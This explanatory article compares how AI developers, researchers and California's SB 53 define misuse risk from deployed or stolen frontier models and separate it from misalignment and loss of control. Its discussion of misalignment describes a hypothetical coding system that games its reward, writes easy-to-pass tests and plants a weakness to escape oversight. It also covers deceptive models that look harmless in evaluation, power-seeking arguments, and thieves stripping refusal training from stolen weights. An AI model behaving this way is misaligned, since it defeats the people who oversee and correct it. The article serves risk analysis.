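# Misuse of deployed or stolen frontier AI models by threat actors

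## What is misuse risk, and who are the threat actors?

Misuse risk is the risk that people use an advanced AI model to cause harm intentionally. AI developers, government institutes and lawmakers apply the term to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and usually to large harms, such as a biological weapon or a cyber attack on a power grid. Misuse includes a terrorist getting help with a pathogen from a chatbot, and an intelligence service stealing a model and running it on its own machines for an attack. Damage that an AI system does unprompted after escaping its operators' control is a separate category, called loss of control.

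Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, defines misuse risk in a footnote as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of misuse, and Google leaves most harms below the severe level to its other policies. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, includes malware and child sexual exploitation under malicious use, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the research nonprofit METR.

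### The parts of the definition

"Threat actor" is a term from computer security. It means a person, group or state that intends harm and tries to use a model for it. A student who follows a model's advice and has a laboratory accident is therefore not a threat actor, however bad the accident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, however, puts attacks and accidents with chemical or biological agents in the same category.

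A "critical capability" is an ability that could determine whether severe harm occurs. Google identifies these by tracing the foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then looking for the smallest set of abilities the model would need for a path to work. That set becomes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer judges that the model could cause severe harm without added protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company had concluded its model Astra met the threshold it labels Critical for cybersecurity. It judged that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person steering each step. A developer can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold without evidence that anyone has tried to exploit the ability.

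Several thresholds depend on uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with working without the model. If a gang would produce a working piece of malware one time in ten unaided and three times in ten with a model's help, the uplift is twenty percentage points. The result depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. Google compares against a world with no generative AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for severe risks, compares against the tools people had in 2021. A developer that compared its model with rival models already on the market would usually report less uplift for the same model. Zhang (2026) similarly argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that two laboratories that assume different attackers can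 seem to measure the same risk while using different baselines.

A "deployed" model is one that is in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, where models run in sealed-off computing environments, from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers. External deployment matters most for misuse. Google requires misuse safeguards only for external release, and relies on background checks and access restrictions to keep its own staff from abusing a model.

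A model is "exfiltrated" when someone copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's systems without permission. Anyone with the weight files and enough hardware can run the model without contacting the company that trained it.

### Why a stolen copy is a different problem

When a model runs as a service, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer has several chances to apply safeguards, the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous virus, the model may have been trained to refuse. If the user finds wording that gets around the refusal, a separate program that scans the conversation may block the answer. Staff may notice a pattern in the account's activity and ban the account, and once they understand the trick, they can block it for every user at once. Google lists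 all of these measures, along with identity checks and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

A thief can run a stolen model on private machines, where the developer can't see requests, block answers or ban an account. The stolen model keeps its refusal training, but the thief can undo this with further training. Zhang describes the same problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can switch off external filters, remove the refusals and add harmful skills in secret, and the developer can't correct or recall the model. A thief has the same control over a stolen model, although its developer never chose to release it.

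Defences against theft therefore have to be in place before the weights are stolen, so developers treat securing the weights as a separate task from safeguarding the service. All twelve policies that METR compared include deployment safeguards, and all except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, include protection of the weights.

The two routes also attract different people. Google reasons that the poorly or moderately funded actors who would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing a model, and it sets its recommended level of security for such models partly for this reason. The argument is sound if a thief keeps the copy private, but weaker if the thief passes it on, because people who could never have stolen the model would then have it without safeguards. Google says a leak of such weights could be very damaging.

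### Kinds of threat actor

Developers vary widely in how much detail they give about the attackers they are guarding against. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the same twelve companies' policies, using the April 2026 versions. Magic, a small coding-AI company, gave the fullest description, of someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and a million dollars of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe attackers at all.

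The vagueness matters in practice because the same model can help one attacker a lot and another hardly at all. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accounted for this difference in version 2.2 of its safety policy, which METR quotes. The policy set one threshold for help to people with a basic technical education and a higher one for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

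Zhang's remedy is a grid of six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An evaluator chooses a tier or range of tiers for each attribute before testing starts.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI models | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Extends what the field thought possible |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
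| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | Institution of a hundred or more |
| Equipment and facilities | Consumer devices and public resources | Large permanent sites, such as high-containment laboratories |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Six months or more |

The grid measures only what attackers can do. Describing the familiar kinds of actor also requires considering their intent, which determines which harms they would attempt.

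Some threat actors are lone individuals. One of Zhang's two worked cases is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, with access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, and persists for several months. Because this person already knows the biology, Zhang suggests that a model would help more with planning and logistics. Zhang also suggests that testers recruit people with doctoral training for this case, since second-year undergraduates would be poor stand-ins. Most lone attackers have far fewer resources. For example, the attacker who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent about $75 at most.

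The other worked case is a criminal group that wants money. It has five people under informal leadership, bought or rented attack tools, between $50,000 and $1 million, and a time horizon of a week or less. The members are skilled with AI but know little about any particular target, so a model is useful to them for researching victims and their weak points. Such a group has little reason to want mass deaths, but it can still do enormous damage if a model lets it attack many more victims at once.

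Terrorist groups seek death and fear, and most are poor. Zhang draws on Oftedal's analysis of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in the same prices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent. Much of the worry about uplift is that a model could replace enough of the expertise this money bought to bring a chemical or biological attack within a small cell's means.

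A state service, such as an intelligence agency or a military weapons programme, ranks near the top of every row. It already has experts, so basic instruction helps it little. A model is useful to it mainly for working faster or for producing designs that its own people could not. States also have the best chance of stealing model weights. Their aims vary more than those of other kinds of actor, from espionage to preparation for war.

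Insiders differ from other threat actors because their position matters more than their numbers or money. In Zhang's grid, they reach the second tier of equipment through a job that gives them access to something restricted. An insider at a biology laboratory may have access to pathogens, and one at an AI company may have access to the model weights. An accomplice who bribes or coerces that employee doesn't need to break in. Google considers its ordinary staff controls enough for now against misuse by employees, but its recommended security for dangerous models adds dedicated insider-risk teams and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, mostly to keep the weights from leaving the company.

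The grid imposes useful discipline, but it is imprecise. Its tiers for time combine records of how long terrorists planned with records of how long hackers stayed undetected inside a network, and Zhang acknowledges that these are different things. The scores in the first worked case don't quite fit either, because the microbiologist has hardly gone beyond consumer chatbots but receives the second tier for skill with AI, which Zhang reserves for people who run models on systems they control. If the scoring is inconsistent in an example made to illustrate it, two companies that score the same terrorist cell will probably disagree.

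### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Some documents define "severe" and "catastrophic" with numerical thresholds, which vary widely. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly committee that analysed the bill, damage means property damage or loss, and the harm must arise from a single incident. Many small, separate frauds would therefore not qualify, whatever their total. The conduct must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or autonomous cyber attacks, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. An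 earlier text of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to the committee's analysis of that version.

OpenAI uses two sets of thresholds for large-scale harm. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as a risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of severe harm or death for "many individuals". In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI kept the dollar figure, changed "many individuals" to thousands of people dead or gravely injured, and renamed the category "severe harm". Its governance framework, written for California and EU law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI says there that its own rules may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

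A cyber attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would cause five times the damage needed to meet California's threshold, but would fall far short of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's threshold may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

Google publishes no figure for "severe" harm. It has a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe", but outsiders cannot tell how much harm that covers either. When two developers each announce that a model is below the threshold for severe harm, they may have ruled out quite different harms.

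### Where the category came from

Researchers were already classifying misuse risks before today's chatbots. In 2018, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grouped the risks by what an attacker would target: digital, physical or political security. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, make some new attacks possible, and make the typical attack better targeted and harder to trace. They also suggested that researchers assess the risks of sensitive work before publishing it, and explore ways for people to use a system through a central provider without receiving a copy. Developers that sell access to a model but keep its weights now use a similar arrangement.

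In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused a system or the system that failed, and so misses the pressures that made the harm likely. They added a third category, structural risk. For example, if better sensors and data analysis made one country's nuclear forces easier to find, its government might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even though nobody had misused a system and no system had malfunctioned.

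Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside extended the scheme in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which separates malicious use, competitive races between developers or states, failures inside organisations, and rogue AI systems that people can no longer control. Each has its own root cause, and in malicious use the cause is somebody's intention. Google's list of misuse, misalignment (a mismatch between what a model pursues and what people intend) and structural risks is similar, and its definition of misuse explicitly includes attackers who have a stolen copy of a model.

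## How is misuse told apart from loss of control?

Researchers distinguish misuse from loss of control by whose goal the harm serves. In misuse, the harm serves a person's goal, while in loss of control, the harmful behaviour is the system's own and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks into a hospital's network and copies the patient records. If a criminal told it to, this is misuse. If a technician had only asked for a report on the hospital's software, and the agent broke in because the records helped it finish, this is misalignment, because nobody wanted the break-in. It becomes loss of control if the hospital can't shut the agent down. The damage and the skill the model needed are the same whether or not someone ordered the break-in.

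### Which actor has bad intent

This criterion comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which plans for AI systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups harms that similar safeguards could prevent, so it sorts them by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, not by subject matter such as cyber attacks.

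The paper distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, the user intentionally uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks, a category Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019, are harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented. Google DeepMind (2025) calls mistakes "accidents" in its announcement of the paper.

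Shah and colleagues treat loss of control as part of misalignment, together with deception and several milder problems, rather than as one of their four categories. So their main contrast is between misuse and misalignment.

The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", but it is hard to tell what an AI system knows. Shah and colleagues therefore classify a harmful output by the reason for it. The output is misaligned if the reason lies in the system or its training and the designers would not endorse it, even if the system could not put the reason into words. If the reason lies outside the system, the output is a mistake, as when a joke about death hurts someone at a funeral that nobody told the system about. A loan system that turns down more applicants from a minority group because part of it reacts to their status is misaligned. A bank could still correct or withdraw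 that system as soon as it noticed, so misalignment covers much more than loss of control.

The more worrying cases involve a system that pursues a long-term goal nobody gave it. In one of the paper's invented examples, a company rewards a programming system each time one of its code changes is put into use. The developers hope to teach it to write good code, but it learns to get changes accepted. It writes tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it plants a weakness that later lets it release code without oversight.

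Two faults in training combine here. First, the reward was a poor measure of what the company wanted. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits such a reward. Second, the system learned a goal that fitted its training but led to unwanted behaviour in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe specification gaming as very common. They also had examples of goal misgeneralisation, but as of April 2025 had not seen it produce long-term goals.

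*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends a general argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a future system better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, would resist human direction. The argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to gather them whatever it was ultimately trying to do.

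They consider an objection from Sharadin that a huge amount of power usually serves a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that overpowering humanity has downsides. They answer that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that more resources would always help achieve a goal with no limit in time or space. Another objection is that a trained system may act on competing habits rather than maximise a single goal. They reply that a general intelligence would very likely be able to plan, and that training could select power-seeking habits if they were useful.

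Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. The case for misuse risk doesn't depend on such an argument about motive, because some people clearly want to cause mass harm. Disputes about misuse risk are mostly about how much a model would help them.

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. If a developer's leaders used their own model to seize power, the harm would be neither, because the developer intended it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count this as misuse, and they worry especially about people with a near-monopoly on AGI. The definition in Google's safety framework can also include such people, since it refers to threat actors and doesn't mention the developer's wishes.

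The two categories can overlap. If a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon, this is misuse because the user intends the harm. It also fits the definition of misalignment, because the model did something its developer had trained it not to do, for reasons that lie in its training. Shah and colleagues accept that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and would apply safeguards from each area a case involves.

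### How Google redrew the line

The last three versions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published between February 2025 and April 2026, define misuse in identical words, but each defines loss of control differently.

In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google distinguished misuse from "deceptive alignment", which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It described two levels of ability. At the lower level, a model would understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out its undermining human control. For this level, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. At the higher level, the monitor would no longer be enough, and Google said only that it was researching what to do.

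The same version listed machine learning research and development (R&D) under misuse. Google worried that someone would use a model to speed up AI research and thereby obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. Version 1.0 also had a separate domain called Autonomy, but Google dropped it and moved most of its concerns about advanced systems to the new section on deceptive alignment.

In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google replaced deceptive alignment with misalignment. The new definition referred to general-purpose agents that are potentially misaligned and "can become difficult to control". An agent could meet this definition without intending to undermine people. Google also moved machine learning R&D out of misuse and into its own section. It reasoned that a model good at AI research might be useful to an outside attacker, but might also be better able to undermine human control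 and might tempt developers to use it more widely and in riskier ways. The misalignment section was still "illustrative only" and had no rule for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google merged machine learning R&D and misalignment into one group, separate from misuse, and gave the whole group rules for accepting risk. Google kept the lower level from version 2.0 almost word for word, but renamed it "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and made it an early warning tier for significant but not severe harm. It removed the higher level, which covered models that could undermine control even under monitoring, and the group's higher thresholds are now based on AI research ability. A model reaches the top threshold if it can do the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

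The merged group therefore covers more than loss of control. Google says that a model at the research thresholds would heighten misalignment, misuse and structural risks at once, and its main reason for protecting such a model's weights so heavily is what a threat actor could do with them. The current framework defines misuse by whose goal is being pursued, but that criterion defines only part of the merged group.

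### How other documents divide the field

Other bodies classify risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts risks by type of capability. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists types of model conduct.

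| Document | Where a person intends the harm | Where the behaviour is the system's own | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment, including loss of control | Mistakes and structural risks |
| Google, version 3.1 | Misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Structural risks, where AI research ability heightens them |
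| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs |
| EU Code of Practice | No single heading: weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation are separate risks | Loss of control | Other systemic risks that the developer identifies |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | No single heading: biological and chemical, and cybersecurity | No heading of its own; AI self-improvement comes closest | Further categories under research |
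| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Evading the control of the developer or user | Unsupervised cyber attacks and certain other crimes |

The European and OpenAI lists mix two kinds of heading. Cyber offence is a type of harm, while loss of control describes how a harm comes about, so an agent that attacked a power company unprompted would fall under both European headings. OpenAI addresses intent at a later stage, where its framework lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model.

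The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) draws the line partly at human oversight. It covers a cyberattack only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same condition applies to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The bill also covers expert-level help with weapons and, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, evading the control of the developer or user.

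On this wording, a cyber attack that a human directs falls outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A criminal who chooses the targets, reads the model's output and approves each step is plainly supervising it, so the attack would not count even if it destroyed $2 billion of property. A criminal who types one instruction and leaves the model to run for a week might be covered, even though the criminal chose the goal in both cases. Coverage of cyber attacks therefore depends on how closely a person supervised the model, not on who wanted the harm. Neither factor matters for weapons, so a terrorist who directs the model throughout is covered.

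Stealing the model first would probably not bring a human-directed attack under the Act's definition. The clause on evading control concerns a model that itself escapes its developer's control, not one whose weights a thief has copied. The attack would still be a crime, but the definition matters because the Act's duties depend on it, including the duty Goodwin describes to share catastrophic risk assessments. A developer that followed the definition narrowly could leave out cyber attacks in which a skilled gang uses a model as a tool, which are a central case of misuse in Google's framework.

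### What the separation changes in practice

Misuse is a concern if a model has a dangerous capability and attackers can reach it. The attacker supplies the intent, so the model's good behavior with ordinary users is little reassurance. Loss of control also depends on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked it for harm, because a model that can deceive its operators may never do so.

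Google's rules reflect this difference. When a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. For machine learning R&D and misalignment, it also considers evidence about the model's propensities. It may accept a model that has reached the stealth level if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

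This is less cautious than what Google planned in version 2.0, where a developer would show either that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control or that monitoring would catch any attempt to do so. Neither argument required trusting the model to behave well. Evidence about propensities is harder to rely on because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a deceptively aligned model could appear harmless during evaluation.

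Developers also assess the two risks differently. Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment is a property of the model, so developers can assess it for any given input by examining the model alone, whereas misuse depends on the setting. For example, restricting a model that can design dangerous viruses to twenty vetted laboratories greatly reduces the risk of misuse without changing the model. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because the harm a misaligned model could do also depends heavily on its permissions. A model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to escape control than one that manages a company's servers.

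Misuse and loss of control are also tested differently. In a misuse test, the developer's staff or outside experts play the attacker and see how far they get. Real attackers may try much harder, so a team that fails to get a working attack out of a model in two weeks has learned little about a group that will keep trying for a year. Shah and colleagues therefore give their testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or detection thresholds loose enough to make the system easier to attack. They also recommend keeping these testers apart from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weakness.

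Google makes an exception for AI research ability. It doubts that any outside group would put significantly more effort than Google does into using models for AI research, so it treats its own progress as evidence of what a model can do. This is reasonable for a company at the frontier, and for this capability it largely removes one of the main difficulties in measuring misuse risk, which is estimating what outsiders could get a model to do.

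In tests for loss of control, the adversary is the model itself. Version 2.0 of Google's framework proposed "control evaluations", in which testers check whether monitoring would catch a model trying to undermine human control. Shah and colleagues borrow the same approach from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. They would limit what it can access and monitor what it does, in case its alignment training has failed.

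A misaligned model can be dangerous inside the company before it is released. Version 3.1 of Google's framework therefore applies misuse safeguards only to external release, but for machine learning R&D and misalignment it also requires deployment safeguards for high-risk internal use, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Version 3.0 had applied this requirement to "large scale" internal use. The new requirement depends on what the model is doing rather than how many people use it, so it can cover a single agent with access to something important.

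Neither group requires these deployment safeguards for further development, although Google still expects adequate security for the weights. This leaves a small gap for misuse, because an outsider would struggle to access a model in training without stealing it. The gap is larger for loss of control, because developers often train agents by letting them act on real computers, where an agent could cause trouble before the developer decides to deploy it.

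Some safeguards address both misuse and loss of control. Securing a model's weights protects against thieves and, as Google notes, against a model that tries to copy itself out. Monitoring can catch a malicious user or a misbehaving agent, although the signs to look for differ.

Other measures may reduce the risk of loss of control but raise the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. By "aligned" they mean that a system tries to do what its designers or users want, so a dictator could rely on an aligned AGI to carry out a plan, but not on a misaligned one. They also conclude that the same trade-off might exist in a milder form for today's systems.

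How much alignment increases misuse risk depends on whose wishes the system follows. A model that does whatever its user asks is very useful to a terrorist, while one that follows its developer's rules over the user's objections can refuse. This removes much of the danger from customers, but none of the danger from a malicious developer or a thief who retrains the model to obey someone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase misuse risk in principle. They look to robustness, methods of controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance to protect against misuse.

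### Does the split hide structural causes?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents overlooks structural causes such as competition. The same objection applies to dividing it into misuse and misalignment. Suppose two companies racing to release a model each cut safety testing from two months to two weeks, and a terrorist then finds a weakness that the longer test would have caught. An investigator who classifies the case as misuse will blame the terrorist and perhaps the faulty safeguard, but not the race. The companies would then keep racing and test the next model for only two weeks too.

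Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, don't deny this. They list structural risk as one of four risk areas and call it a much bigger category than the others. They leave it out of their technical plan because each structural risk tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. They separate misuse from misalignment because protection against bad human actors differs greatly from protection against bad AI actors, and engineers need to know which one they are building. Identity checks may stop a terrorist from opening an account, but they do nothing about an AI agent already working inside the company. Someone who knew that competition had shortened the tests still wouldn't know which of these protections was missing.

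This is a good defence of using the split to assign safeguards, but competition also affects how strong those safeguards have to be. When Google judges whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies offer equally capable models with weaker protection. If they do, its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is correct for each individual release, but if every developer applies it, one careless company can lower the standard for all the others. Google acknowledges part of the problem in the same document, saying that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

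## Which threat models belong to misuse?

A threat model describes how an actor could use access to a model, and an ability the model supplies, to cause a specific harm. It belongs to misuse if the actor wants the harm. The large developers agree that biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks fit this description and are severe enough to plan for. They disagree about manipulation, fraud and nuclear weapons. In setting their thresholds, they also mostly assume the actor is an outsider, not someone who runs a government or the AI company itself.

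### Building a threat model

Developers build a threat model by choosing an actor and its level of access, identifying the step that currently stops that actor, and asking which ability would overcome the obstacle and what harm would follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, describes how companies do this for cyber attacks. They start from the worst plausible outcomes, often guided by past attacks, and break each attack into a sequence of stages called a kill chain. They then look for bottlenecks, the stages where an attacker is most likely to fail and a model's help would matter most.

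Suppose a gang of five wants to extort money from a chain of hospitals and has an ordinary paid account with an AI company. The members can trick an employee into giving up a password, and they know how to demand a ransom. But each time they explore a hospital's network, they set off an alarm and the hospital locks them out. If a model gives them the ability to move through a defended network unnoticed, they can shut down every hospital in the chain at once, and patients may die.

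A different actor or kind of access would change the result. State hackers can already move through networks unnoticed, so the same model would mainly save them time. If the gang had downloaded an open-weight model instead of opening an account, no company could cut off its access.

In the hospital example, the gang already has two of the three abilities it needs, so Google's rule of the smallest sufficient set sets the threshold at the third. If the threshold required a model to have all three, the gang could succeed with a model below it. If it required only general knowledge of network security, almost any current model would cross it, and the company would learn nothing from the result.

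The company then needs a test for the missing ability. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, the model goes on to harder tests, such as a simulated company network with several machines and standard defences. Meta's example of a high-risk result is a model that completes at least one such attack from start to finish without triggering an alert, which the hospital gang couldn't do.

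Meta sets no threshold for nuclear weapons because the main difficulty is getting the material, and expert information from a model would not remove that difficulty. Google includes nuclear and radiological weapons in the same domain as chemical and biological ones. The practical difference may be small, because Google's threshold still requires a model to add to the expected harm, which it can't do if attackers still can't get the material.

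### Where developers set the thresholds

Google has three misuse domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber, and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the CBRN threshold if, in the scenarios Google uses for reference, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to result in additional expected harm at the same scale, and this threshold doesn't specify an actor. Google calls its harmful manipulation threshold exploratory.

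Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, it would add ten expected deaths a year. Google's wording can be read in two ways here. The model could count as crossing the threshold because it made a severe attack more likely, or as falling short because ten expected deaths are not a severe harm. The first reading is more cautious and probably closer to what Google means, since almost no model would cross the threshold under the second.

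The other developers' thresholds name different actors and different degrees of automation. The OpenAI wording below comes from METR and the Frontier Model Forum.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
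| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help that lets novices create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without a person | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
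| Meta | Contributes substantially to known medium-impact weapons for less skilled actors, or to high-impact or new ones for skilled actors | Contributes substantially to cheaper large-scale attacks, automated exploitation of unknown flaws, or mass fraud |

Anthropic's thresholds are harder to compare because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's cyber threshold as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but this wording dates from the earlier policy.

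According to the Forum, most cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. It adds that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a suspected Russian state group that used Claude to automate much of its espionage. The gap in the frameworks already matters, because a threshold for novices would not cover this use.

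Meta's second version made its thresholds easier to reach. An earlier wording of its first cyber threshold, which the Forum still lists, required a model to break into a company network protected according to best practice. The threshold now requires only that the network have protection typical of its kind, which for a hospital may be far from best practice. Meta also used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, as the essential factor. For most purposes, it now asks whether the model would contribute substantially, as one material factor among others.

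The same revision also relaxed the consequences of reaching the high threshold. The old rule for such a model was "Do not release", but Meta may now deploy it if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model rated high-risk under the new rules may therefore reach the public sooner than one rated high-risk under the old rules. Whether the change is safer depends on how well the mitigations work.

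### How a harm gets onto the list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it with tests that closely reflect the danger. The harm must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must either occur at once or have no feasible remedy.

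Meta uses four similar criteria. It doesn't list measurability separately, but it counts a path as plausible only if testers can simulate it.

These criteria keep the list short enough for a company to test every item. They also exclude some harms for reasons unrelated to their size. A harm that builds up over ten years fails the last criterion even if it eventually affects more people than an epidemic. A harm that nobody knows how to simulate is also excluded, even though it could be large. Meta acknowledges that gradual or partly reversible harms can be catastrophic, but leaves them to its other safety processes.

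### Why AI research ability cuts across the categories

An actor with a model that is very good at AI research could use it to build another model with whatever dangerous ability the first one lacks. For example, a terrorist group could steal a model that knows little biology but can design and run training experiments as well as a leading laboratory. The group could then have it train a second model that specializes in biology and has no safeguards. The stolen model would have passed the developer's tests for biological risk.

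Google makes this argument in its section on machine learning research. Its lower threshold applies when a model has been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Google says unrestricted access to such a model could significantly increase a threat actor's ability to reach more powerful models and other critical capabilities. The higher threshold applies when a model can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. An actor with such a model and enough computing power might quickly go far beyond the other thresholds.

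The need for computing power limits who could do this. A small cell with a stolen model and a few rented processors couldn't train a frontier model, whatever advice it received. Google adds that acceleration will probably come from models built into a company's working systems, so a thief who took only the weights would have less than the company does. Both limits apply much less to a state.

The same ability can also lead to loss of control or to structural harm, because it could speed up AI development beyond what people can oversee. Meta lists autonomous AI research under loss of control because it worries that new capabilities and behaviours would emerge faster than a company could evaluate them, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

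### Manipulation

Google's manipulation threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings by talking to people, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google says that research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially.

Other developers treat persuasion differently. OpenAI stopped tracking it in version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, and left it to its rules for model behaviour, usage policies and misuse investigations. Meta's framework has no manipulation domain. METR found that only some of the twelve policies it compared covered advanced persuasion.

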